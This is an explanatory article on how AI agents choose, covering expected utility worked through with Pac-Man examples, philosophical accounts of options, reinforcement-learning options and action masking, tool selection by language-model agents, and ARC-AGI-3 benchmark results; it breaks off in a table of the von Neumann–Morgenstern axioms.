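# Options and utility functions in AI agents

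## What an agent needs in order to choose

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Weichert (2026), in *Agents and Environments*, a lecture for the introductory AI course at the University of Washington, applies this broad definition to people, the video game character Pac-Man and a pocket calculator, which senses key presses and acts on a digit display. Russell and Norvig (2010) acknowledge in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, that calling a calculator an agent does little to explain it. They treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, and the tool becomes useful when a system must choose among several possible actions.

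Decision theory treats choosing as a comparison. The agent predicts the outcome of each option, scores the outcomes, and picks the option whose outcome scores highest. Besides its beliefs, it needs a set of options and a utility function to do this. An option is anything the agent could choose at that point, from a single move to a whole plan. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

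### The parts of a decision problem

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the parts of a decision with someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The options are to take the umbrella or leave it at home. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. The walker has to consider every state that may be the actual one, but here it is enough to sort them into rain and no rain. An outcome is what results from an option in a given state, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. The entry assigns a utility of 5 to being dry but encumbered, 0 to being wet, and 10 to being dry and free, and it gives rain a probability of 0.6. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

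Those two totals are expected utilities. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the general formula, which for an option Aᵢ and possible states S₁ to Sₘ comes to

EU(Aᵢ) = p(S₁) · u(Oᵢ₁) + p(S₂) · u(Oᵢ₂) + … + p(Sₘ) · u(Oᵢₘ)

Here p(S₁) is the probability that S₁ is the actual state, Oᵢ₁ is the outcome of option Aᵢ in that state, and u is the utility function. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, or any of the tied options if several share the highest value.

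Utility in this formula only measures how strongly the agent pursues something, relative to everything else it pursues. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, warns against picturing an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream to get some further thing called utility.

The framework is older than AI. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey used expected utility to infer people's beliefs from their actions, and in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he reinterpreted the probabilities in his theory as a matter of consistency instead of psychology. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and proved that any preferences among gambles that obey certain axioms can be represented by an expected utility function. A decade later, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities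 from preferences alone. He also introduced the now standard division into acts, states and outcomes.

### Pac-Man at a junction

Many university courses teach these ideas with a version of Pac-Man that John DeNero and Dan Klein developed at the University of California, Berkeley. On each turn, Pac-Man moves one square through a maze or stands still, while ghosts roam the same corridors. It wins by eating every pellet and loses by touching a ghost. A few squares hold capsules that scare the ghosts for 40 moves, and Pac-Man can eat a ghost while it is scared.

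The game file by DeNero and Klein, *pacman.py*, sets the scoring. Pac-Man loses 1 point for each move. He gains 10 points for eating a pellet, 200 for eating a scared ghost, and a further 500 for eating the last pellet, which wins the game. If he touches a ghost that is not scared, he loses 500 points and the game ends. A capsule earns no points, so it is worth eating only for what Pac-Man can do afterwards. The file also separates the parts of the decision problem into functions that return the legal moves, the state that follows from a given move, and the score.

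Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction and can only go left or right. The left square holds a pellet, one of many still on the board, but there is a 0.1 chance that a ghost that isn't scared also ends up there. The right square is empty and safe. The utility function is the game's score, counting only the points from this move.

| Option | No ghost on the left square (0.9) | Ghost on the left square (0.1) | Expected utility |
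|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 − 500 = −491 | −41 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The −491 includes the pellet's 10 points because the code credits the pellet before it checks for a collision. Going left is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−491) = 8.1 − 49.1 = −41. Going right is worth −1, so an agent that follows the rule goes right and gives up the pellet.

If the ghost arrives with probability p, left is worth 9 − 500p and right is worth −1. The two are equal when p is 0.02, because the pellet adds 10 points and death subtracts 500. Left is therefore the better choice only when the risk of death is below one in fifty.

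The best move depends on the scoring as well as on the ghost. *Week 1*, a course page from the Technical University of Denmark, describes much the same scoring and calls it "an arbitrary choice". If dying lost Pac-Man 50 points instead of 500, going left would be worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−41) = 4, and he would go for the pellet, in the same maze and with the same 10% risk. If the ghost were scared, meeting it would bring 209 points and going left would be worth 29.

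The 0.1 is the chance that a ghost reaches the left square if Pac-Man goes there. The game's default ghosts move at random, so Pac-Man's move does not affect this chance. But a ghost that chases Pac-Man is more likely to come left when Pac-Man does. For such cases, the agent needs the probability of each outcome supposing it takes the option in question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the formula this way. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret that supposition in some cases, such as when somebody has predicted the choice in advance, but this problem does not arise with a ghost in a maze.

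The table is also a drastic simplification. It has two states, while Weichert counts about 74 trillion for a small maze with 120 positions and 30 pellets. Savage used the term "grand world" for a problem that spells out everything relevant. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's condition that an agent working with a smaller problem must have good reason to believe the full one would give the same answer. The condition holds for the points from a single move, because the rest of the board hardly affects them. Whether it holds for a whole game is less obvious, because a Pac-Man that dies also loses every pellet it would have eaten later, and the −491 doesn't include that loss.

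### Taking the parts away

Without the score, the program can still predict that moving left leads to a pellet and, one time in ten, also to a ghost, and that moving right leads to bare floor. These predictions alone give it no reason to prefer either move. According to Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the only reason to choose one action over another is that it leads to more desirable outcomes. The program could still pick its moves at random, and a key press on the DTU page starts a Pac-Man agent that does this. But such an agent would go left just as often if the ghost were certain to be there.

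If the agent has the score back but "right" is missing from its list of options, it goes left. Left scores −41, the highest score on the list, so the agent takes a 10% risk of death for one pellet, although a much better square is one step away. The rule only compares the options on the list and picks the highest score, however low, so the agent can't detect that an option is missing.

An agent that loses its model of outcomes still has "left" and "right" on its list and a score that assigns 10 to pellets and −500 to death, but it cannot use the score to compare the moves. The score applies to outcomes, so a move has a value only through the outcomes it leads to. Weichert therefore lists a model of how the world changes in response to actions among the things a planning agent must have.

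An agent can compare options without probabilities, but it may then reject the option that is better on average. If it knows what might happen on the left but not how likely each outcome is, it can still compare the worst cases, −491 for left and −1 for right, and go right. It would also go right if the true chance of a ghost were one in a million, when expected utility favours going left for the pellet by almost 10 points. Russell and Norvig note that descriptions of an environment without probabilities usually go together with a demand that the agent succeed whatever happens, which is stricter than a demand that it do well on average. Any choice by comparison therefore requires options, some model of what they lead to and some ranking of the results, and the expected utility rule also requires probabilities.

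### Acting without comparing

That is the only sense in which an agent "must" have these parts. Plenty of agents act without comparing anything.

The simplest program in DeNero and Klein's *searchAgents.py*, a file of example agents for the same game, is GoWestAgent. It goes west if west is a legal move and otherwise stops. It reads the list of legal moves only to check for west, and it uses no score and makes no predictions. *Project 1*, a UT Austin course page, calls it "a trivial reflex agent" and has students watch it win in one maze and get stuck in another where Pac-Man has to turn. At the junction above, where west is to the left, it would go left whatever the ghost probability.

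A reflex agent responds to the present situation by a fixed rule, without considering what its action will lead to. A driver does this when braking because the brake lights ahead come on. Such agents can be perfectly rational. In an example from Russell and Norvig, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares sucks if its square is dirty and moves to the other square if not. Suppose clean squares stay clean and the designer awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. No other program then has a higher expected total, yet this one contains no utility function. If the designer also deducts a point for every movement, the same program does badly because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean.

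A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation. Programmers don't have to write it by hand, because training can produce it. In the general scheme that Russell and Norvig describe, a component called the critic measures how well the agent is doing against a fixed standard outside the agent, and another component uses that feedback to adjust how the agent picks its actions. After training, the agent may have only a set of learned responses and no stored score, even though a score shaped all of those responses.

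Thoma separates two uses of expected utility theory that fit these cases. An agent can use the theory as a guide to action by calculating the expected utility of each option and choosing the highest. The theory can also serve as a standard for judging actions, under which an act is rational if it has the highest expected utility, however the agent arrived at it. Agents that estimate expected utilities badly may do better by this standard if they follow a simple rule instead of calculating. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how an agent chooses. For example, in a maze with a single corridor running west, GoWestAgent and a careful planner make identical moves. Because of the same ambiguity, researchers need experiments to find out whether a language model has anything like a utility function.

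One reason to build an agent that compares options, even if a rule can do as well, is the size the rule might need to be. A complete table of the right response to every possible history would work perfectly for any agent, but Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for chess alone would have at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. A short rule like the vacuum cleaner's avoids the table, but somebody has to find one, and it tends to work only in the circumstances it came from.

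Their other example is a taxi at a road junction. It can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the correct choice depends on its destination. A reflex taxi follows rules about when to turn, which work for only one destination. A goal-based agent has a model and a description of the situation it should bring about, and it looks for actions that lead there. A new destination therefore changes all its turns at once. If it starts to rain, a single correction to its estimate of how well the brakes work changes every decision that depends on braking.

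A goal, however, only separates outcomes that achieve it from outcomes that don't. Many routes get the taxi to its destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others, and a utility-based agent can rank them. Russell and Norvig identify two situations where goals are inadequate but utilities still work: when goals conflict, and when the agent has several goals but can't be certain of achieving any of them. Pac-Man faces some of both at the junction. It must go left to eat a pellet and right to stay clear of ghosts, and neither goal specifies the 2% threshold at which one should give way to the other.

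### The designer's score and the agent's

The vacuum cleaner went from rational to irrational because the performance measure changed, even though its program stayed the same. The performance measure is the designer's criterion of success, and it scores the sequence of states that the agent's surroundings go through. Russell and Norvig insist that it score the surroundings and not the agent's opinion of itself, since otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by deluding itself that it had done well. In the Pac-Man software, the game file keeps this score whatever program is steering, so GoWestAgent gets a total like any other player.

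A utility function, by contrast, is a part of the agent that the agent uses to choose. Russell and Norvig call it "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". If the two agree, an agent that maximises its own expected utility is also rational by the designer's standard, but there is no guarantee that they agree. The junction example made them the same by using the game's score as Pac-Man's utility function.

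DeNero and Klein's example agents include two whose own scoring differs from the game's. StayEastSearchAgent and StayWestSearchAgent use the same search method and differ only in their cost functions. (A cost function is a utility function with the sign reversed, so the agent looks for the lowest total.) A step into column x of the maze adds (1/2)ˣ to the first agent's total and 2ˣ to the second's. In column 10 that is about 0.001 for the first and 1,024 for the second, so the first keeps to the east side of the maze and the second to the west. The game subtracts 1 point for every step, wherever it falls. StayWestSearchAgent will take a long detour through the western columns to avoid a short path further east, and it loses a game point for every extra step, even though its path is the best one under its own cost function.

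## Listing the agent's options

The junction example started with Pac-Man's two options already listed. In the actual game, a function lists his options before every move. A course assignment from Stanford University describes this function, getLegalActions, which returns the legal moves from among north, south, east, west and stop. The number of legal moves depends on the walls around him. In an east-west corridor, Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop, and at a crossroads he can make all five moves.

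The function returns single moves, but an agent could also choose among plans. With five moves at each of ten steps there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 plans, and even in a corridor with three legal moves at every step there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. These plans fix all ten moves in advance, whatever the ghosts do. A plan that reacts to the ghosts needs a move for every situation that might come up. Suppose one ghost turns one of two ways after each of Pac-Man's moves. A ten-step plan must then specify 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 moves, one for each sequence of turns the ghost might have made so far. There are 5¹⁰²³ such plans, or about 10⁷¹⁵.

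No agent can go through a list that long, so someone or something has to shorten it. Theories of choice mostly start from a finished list, and there is little philosophical work on where the list comes from, according to the conference abstract *Options as mentalia* (2026). The existing work begins with the more basic question of what an option is.

### What counts as an option

Savage defines an act as a function that assigns one outcome to each state. The junction has two states (ghost or no ghost on the left square) and three outcomes: Pac-Man eats the pellet and lives, eats it and dies, or crosses bare floor. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 acts. Two of them are going left and going right, but no move produces the other seven. One of the seven gives Pac-Man the pellet if there is no ghost and bare floor if there is. It would be worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8 points, far more than either real move,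 but he could have it only if he knew in advance where the ghost would go.

Savage's theory requires the agent to rank all nine functions anyway. His axioms use functions that give the same outcome in every state to separate how much the agent likes an outcome from how likely the agent thinks it is. In one such function, a ghost kills Pac-Man at the junction even in the state where no ghost comes, which is impossible.

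Richard Jeffrey avoided these impossible acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by treating an act as a proposition, a claim that is true or false, which the agent can make true if he pleases, such as "Pac-Man goes left". The expected utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could come true. But this gives an expected utility even to propositions that the agent can't make true. The claim that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, yet nobody can now make it true. Jeffrey's theory therefore needs a rule for which propositions count as options.

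In "Options and the Subjective Ought", a chapter of *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) tries to give a rule for what counts as an option. The chapter is about what an agent ought to do given its beliefs, which may be wrong. Hedden argues that an option must be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

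His main case is a hiker, Jane, who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and getting across would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. If fording counts as an option, the expected utility formula gives the wrong answer, because it evaluates fording on the supposition that she fords. Every outcome in which she tries and fails then has probability zero. Suppose getting across has a utility of 10, turning back 4 and a failed attempt −20. Fording then has an expected utility of 10, which is higher than turning back. But if Jane thinks she has an even chance of getting across, trying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so she should turn back.

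Hedden then adds a twin who has the same beliefs and desires as Jane but can't ford her own creek. If options were whatever an agent is able to do, Jane ought to ford and her twin ought to turn back, although neither can tell which of them she is. Limiting options to what an agent *knows* it can do doesn't help. If both women were confident of getting across, Jane would know that she could, while her twin would be mistaken, so their options would still differ.

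Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it can make at that moment. Jane can decide to ford the creek and still end up in the water, so the formula now includes that outcome. The decisions open to her depend only on her own mind. On a view Hedden takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, she can decide to do anything unless she believes the decision would be ineffective. Robot designers often list options in a similar way, as commands to the motors instead of movements, because a wheel may slip. In Pac-Man the distinction hardly matters, since a legal move always succeeds.

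Treating options as decisions also changes some verdicts. Suppose you would like to stay home from church, and you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip it but not people who oversleep. If oversleeping is likely enough, staying home can look attractive when you average over the ways it might happen, but deciding to stay home looks terrible. Hedden thinks the second verdict is right, and that seems correct, since nobody can use the first one to make a choice.

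Hedden considers a more troublesome case, adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a demon watches an agent's brain and strikes the agent down just before it can make a certain decision. An unwatched agent with the same beliefs and desires can make that decision, so the two agents have different options. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone under such interference. But no agent can rule out a demon by introspection, so this reply implies that an agent can't be sure it has any options at all.

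The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Hedden wrongly attributes the view refuted by the creek example to Jeffrey and David Lewis. The objection seems fair in Jeffrey's case. In a later essay, which Hedden himself quotes, Jeffrey describes an option as something the agent can be *sure* is true if he wishes it to be, and Jane can't be sure of getting across. Lewis defined options as the most detailed descriptions of the agent's present action that the agent can make true at will. In *What are our options?*, Schwarz points out a separate flaw in this definition. Anyone who can raise a hand at will can also make it true that they raise a hand *and* Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. That description is more detailed, but the extra detail has nothing to do with the agent.

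Schwarz gives the example of a button that may or may not be a light switch. The list can include "pressing the button" but not "turning on the light by pressing the button", because the agent has to consider what happens if the button does something else. The practical lesson from the dispute is to describe an option only by what choosing it is certain to involve, and to put everything else among the outcomes.

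### How much one option covers

An agent's options can be described at different levels of detail, which philosophers call the grain of an option. The smallest thing Pac-Man can do is take a step, such as going west. For the person playing, that step involves moving a thumb, which takes many small muscle contractions. The same step can also be part of a plan to reach a capsule. The grain can change which option is best. The philosopher Douglas Portmore makes this the central problem of *What Are Our Options?*, a paper on what agents ought to do.

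The standard case is Professor Procrastinate, which Hedden adapts from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor invites you to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, declining would be acceptable, and accepting without writing it would be worst. You believe that if you accept, you will probably never write it. In this example, the three results have utilities of 10, 4 and 0, and the chance that you write the article if you accept is 0.1. If the options are "accept" and "decline", accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, less than the 4 for declining, so you should decline. If they are "accept and write", "accept and don't write" and "decline", the best option is "accept and write", which is worth 10, so you should accept. The two recommendations conflict, even though both lists cover everything you might do.

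Hedden's account gives a single list of options. If you believe you wouldn't carry out a decision to accept and write, then on Bratman's view you can't make that decision, and even if you could, it would score badly, so you should decide to decline. For Portmore, options are instead the actions an agent can "scrupulously" secure, roughly those it would carry out given attitudes it is able and permitted to have now. If a professor really would write after making a firm resolution, then writing is an option for her, even if she doubts herself. On both accounts, a long plan is an option only if something in the present can make the later steps happen. Programs can usually meet this condition more easily than the professor can. For example, a Pac-Man agent can store a route and follow it.

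The grain of the options matters even when self-control is not an issue. Suppose Pac-Man has a capsule just to his left and a row of pellets to his right. After eating the capsule, he could catch a cornered ghost in five more moves. A step left immediately earns −1 point, and a step right earns 9. Over six moves, the left route earns 200 − 6 = 194 points and the right route earns 60 − 6 = 54. An agent that lists single moves and scores them by immediate points goes right, while one that lists six-move plans goes left.

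Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, addresses this problem with a narrower sense of "option", which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option in this sense consists of a set of states in which the agent can start it, a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a rule giving the chance that it stops in each state. A single action is an option that always stops after one step. For Pac-Man, "follow this corridor to the next junction" would be a useful option. If junctions are five squares apart and each offers three ways on, the agent makes only two decisions in ten steps and has nine routes to compare instead of 9,765,625 sequences of actions.

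A Pac-Man that can choose only at junctions makes fewer decisions, but it will walk into a ghost that enters the corridor when it is halfway along. Sutton and colleagues therefore let the agent interrupt an option whenever starting another would be worth more than continuing, and they proved that this never lowers the expected total reward if the agent's estimates are correct. A designer can also keep the single moves on the list alongside the longer options, which leaves every route available but loses some of the saving from deciding less often.

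### What one more option is worth

For an ideal chooser, adding an option never lowers the best expected utility on the list. Let A be the set of options and x a new one. Then

max EU over A and x together ≥ max EU over A

because the best option in A is still there. If x is worse, the agent ignores it, and if x is better, the agent gains the difference. Putting the missing "right" back on the list at the junction, for example, is worth 40 points. A third option worth −200 would then add nothing and cost nothing.

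This proof assumes that adding x doesn't change the value of the other options. Other agents can make that assumption false. Suppose hackers can lock a company's files but will do so only if they expect a ransom. Losing the files would cost the company 50, and the ransom is 10. If the company has no way to pay, the hackers leave it alone and it loses nothing. If it can pay, they attack and it pays 10. Having the option to pay therefore leaves the company worse off, even though paying is the better choice once it has been attacked. Thomas Schelling based much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on cases like this, in which a party gains by visibly giving up an option. Stranger cases arise when the other party predicts the agent's reasoning, because the agent must then reason about its own choice.

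An extra option can also hurt an agent that scores it wrongly. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) retells the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras to collect it, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more of them than before. People reacted to the governor's use of the option, not to his having it. A governor who foresaw the breeding would have given the bounty a low score and lost nothing by having it on the list.

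Comparing options takes time, too. A program that scores a million plans a second needs about ten seconds for Pac-Man's 9,765,625 ten-step plans. Adding a sixth move, such as a jump, raises the number of plans to 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176, which take about a minute to score. If the ghosts keep moving during that time, they could catch Pac-Man before the program finishes. A longer list also gives the agent more chances to pick an option that only looks good if the scores contain random errors.

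### Options the agent does not know about

An agent can score an option it thinks is unlikely to work, but not one it has never thought of. Decision theorists call the second case unawareness, which differs from assigning a low probability because the agent hasn't assigned the option any probability.

Halpern and colleagues suggest that the governor was unaware that people might breed snakes. In their model, an action sets some variables and lets the agent observe others. The governor sets the bounty and observes the number of cobras. He considers several theories of how the two are connected, but none allows the bounty to increase the number of cobras. When the number does increase, he can't update his beliefs with standard probability theory, because he would have to divide by the probability he gave to what he observed, which was zero. The model therefore gives the agent a reserve set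 of beliefs for every such surprise.

The governor finds out that he was wrong. Halpern and colleagues contrast him with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Every sunrise fits the belief, so the tribe never revises it. They call this a steady state, in which the action that looks best to the agent produces only evidence that its beliefs already explain. The tribe could learn the truth by skipping the ritual, but skipping it would be irrational given what the tribe believes.

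Marie-Louise Vierø, one of the model's three developers, had earlier worked with Edi Karni on how an agent's probabilities should change when it discovers a new option or outcome. In their 2013 theory, a state specifies the outcome that each known act would have. Two acts and three possible outcomes give 3² = 9 states. Discovering a third act splits each state into three, making 27. Under their rule, which they named reverse Bayesianism, the possibilities the agent already considered keep the same relative probabilities. If an agent gives two possibilities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then discovers a third and gives it 0.2, the first two fall to 0.72 and 0.08, which keeps their ratio at nine to one.

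Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair, not just good friends. Then someone mentions a possibility you hadn't considered, that they are planning your surprise birthday party. Friendship now seems more likely relative to an affair than it did before, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed. Pac-Man could have the same problem if he discovers a tunnel behind him. Ghosts can presumably use it too, so the 0.1 chance of meeting one on the left may no longer be right.

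### Masks and affordances

A neural network that plays a game usually has a fixed set of outputs, one for each action the game ever allows. A network playing Pac-Man, for example, scores all five moves even when walls block two of them. The usual fix is action masking, in which the program replaces the score of every illegal action with a very large negative number before converting the scores to probabilities. This makes the probability of each illegal action effectively zero. If the network scores all five moves equally, each has probability 0.2. Masking north and south raises the probability of each of the other three to one third.

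The alternative to masking illegal actions is to let the agent try them and penalise it until it stops. Shengyi Huang and Santiago Ontañón compared the two methods in a simple real-time strategy game in 2020. Masking kept working as maps grew and the number of illegal actions rose. Agents trained with penalties struggled to find any reward on the larger maps because they were using their training to learn which actions were illegal, information already available from the rules.

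Masking requires someone to know the rules, and nobody has a list of legal moves for a kitchen, but a robot can learn one. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment lets an animal do. A chair, for example, affords sitting. In 2020, Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues defined affordances for reinforcement learning. Under their definition, an action is afforded in a state if it achieves an intended change there, such as moving the agent one square. The agent learns from experience which pairs of states and actions qualify, then plans with only those. This can make planning faster, but the agent may leave out a useful action.

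SayCan, a robot system that Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google presented in 2022, uses graded affordances. A language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be for an instruction, a separate network estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot is standing, and the system multiplies the two. Suppose someone asks for help with a spilled drink. "Pick up the sponge" might get 0.5 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, because no sponge is in reach, for a score of 0.05. "Find a sponge" might get 0.3 and 0.9, for a score of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Applied to Jane's creek, this method would keep the doubtful option on the list, unlike Hedden's, but lower its score to reflect the chance of failure.

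### Tools and permissions

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it treats some of that text as calls to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a file editor. Developers usually list each tool's name, description and inputs in the model's prompt. When the model writes a call, the program can run it, refuse it or ask a person for approval. The option set therefore depends on both the tools listed in the prompt and the calls the program permits. Designers also withhold permissions as a safeguard. If the prompt lists a tool that the model has no permission to use, the model is in the same position as Jane's twin, because it can decide to make the call but the call will fail.

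The number of tools is a poor measure of the number of options. An agent with one tool that runs any command on a computer has more options than an agent with a hundred tools that each look up one kind of record. But the number of tools does affect how well models choose. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model that saw every available tool picked the right one 92.4% of the time when there were 15 tools and 78.2% of the time when there were 640. With a catalogue of tools from the cloud provider Alibaba, the descriptions of 752 or more tools no longer fitted into the model's input.

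Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time with 15 tools and 0.2% of the time with 640, so 78.2% is still impressive. But it is a clear loss, and an ideal chooser would have no loss. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites an earlier study with losses from 7% to 85% as catalogues grew, a range so wide that the details of the tools and models must matter a great deal.

Similar tools seem to be one reason that giving an agent more tools doesn't always help. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not reliably improve problem solving and sometimes made it worse. The paper attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, which crowd the right tool out of the search results or confuse the model when both appear. More tools also mean more descriptions for the model to read.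 *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) before the user had asked for anything.

One response is to search the catalogue first and show the model a shortlist, but the shortlist can leave out the right tool. A longer shortlist is more likely to include it, though partly by chance. If 4 of the 58 tools would do the job, a *random* shortlist of 20 includes at least one of them about 83% of the time. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports that when systems showed the model 100 items instead of 10, the search almost always included a right one, but the model's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points.

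*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tests shortlists whose length varies with the request, drawn from a catalogue of 3,251 tools. A fixed list of five included the right tool slightly more often than the variable lists, 64.7% of the time against 61.9%. But the fixed list always missed the right tool when the search ranked it sixth or lower, while the variable lists included it in 16.7% of those cases. The variable lists were also generally shorter, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, chose correctly from them 93.1% of the time, against 87.1% with the fixed five. When the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the gap widened to 76.8% against 60.9%. A list of five is therefore too short for some requests, but it can also be long enough for the wrong tools to distract the model.

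### Games that state neither rules nor goal

With tools, the model gets a description of what each option does. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI reasoning, left out such descriptions in the video games it presents in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and takes one action. Depending on the game, the actions are some or all of five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, for a maximum of 4,102. The player knows which actions are legal but not what they do or what counts as winning. The instructions to AI models include "Your goal is to win" but don't explain how.

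An ARC-AGI-3 player starts with a list of options and has to work out what each option leads to and how outcomes are scored. Choosing at random rarely works, because the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

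The scoring rewards players that learn from few actions. If a strong but typical human needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the result and the last for 5/15, so a model that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. To save money, the official test stops a model after five times the median human number of actions, when finishing the level would earn at most 4%.

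Keeping systematic records was enough for a respectable start on ARC-AGI-3. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) used an untrained program that mapped the screens it had seen and the actions it had tried on each. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels on a preview set of six games, well ahead of the language models of the time. When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%.

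Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best official score had risen to 7.78% by July, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In their own system, a model writes its guess at the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. The system scored 99% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones in the official test.

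In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games in the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between turns. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. The legal actions were the same in both setups, so the 37-point gap came from how well the model could retain what it had worked out about them.

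By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% in the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the same setup and 100% with its reasoning preserved (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). In December, Faisal (2026, *ARC Prize 2026*) reported that Tufa Labs had won a separate competition for programs that run offline, with a score of 72.56%.

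## Putting numbers on outcomes

An agent that knows its options and what each may lead to still needs a way to evaluate the results. Pac-Man comes with a scoring system, but a household robot doesn't, so someone has to work out what the numbers should be and whether the robot needs numbers at all.

### When a ranking is enough

If every option leads to a known outcome, an agent only needs a ranking of the outcomes to choose between them. Suppose Pac-Man prefers 30 points to 10 and 10 to none. He takes the 30 whenever he can get it, whether the three outcomes have utilities of 30, 10 and 0 or 3, 2 and 1. Economists call such a utility function ordinal, because only the order of its numbers matters.

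Suppose Pac-Man can have 10 points for certain or an even chance of 30 points or none. If the points are his utilities, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so he should gamble. If his utilities are the square roots of the points, the outcomes keep the same order, but the gamble is worth 0.5 × 5.48 = 2.74 and the certain 10 points are worth 3.16, so he should take the 10 points.

A utility function is cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between its values mean something. These sizes determine which risks are worth taking. If utility equals points, going from 10 points to 30 is twice as big a gain as going from 0 to 10, so it is worth an even chance of ending up with nothing. If utility is the square root of points, going from 10 to 30 is a smaller gain than going from 0 to 10 (2.32 against 3.16), and it is no longer worth that risk.

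The scale is still arbitrary. Doubling every score and adding 5 turns 30, 10 and 0 into 65, 25 and 5. The gamble is then worth 35 and the sure thing 25, so Pac-Man still gambles. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of change, since it multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. (The 5 goes on once per outcome. Adding 5 to the reward for every *step* could change the choice, because longer games would collect it more often.)

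Agents that judge options by their worst case need only a ranking of outcomes, even under uncertainty. In *Uncertainty and Utilities*, a lecture for the AI course at UT Austin, Zhu compares an option that leads to 0 or 40 with one that leads to 20 or 30. The second has the better worst case, and squaring all the numbers doesn't change that. If the outcomes are equally likely, the second also has the better average, 25 against 20. But after squaring, the first has the better average, 800 against 650.

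### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal utilities from preferences alone. The agent in their theorem compares lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. L ≽ M means the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M means it strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M means it is indifferent. The theorem has four axioms.

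| Axiom | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both) | The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if it finds them equally good. |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Preferences don't go round in circles. |
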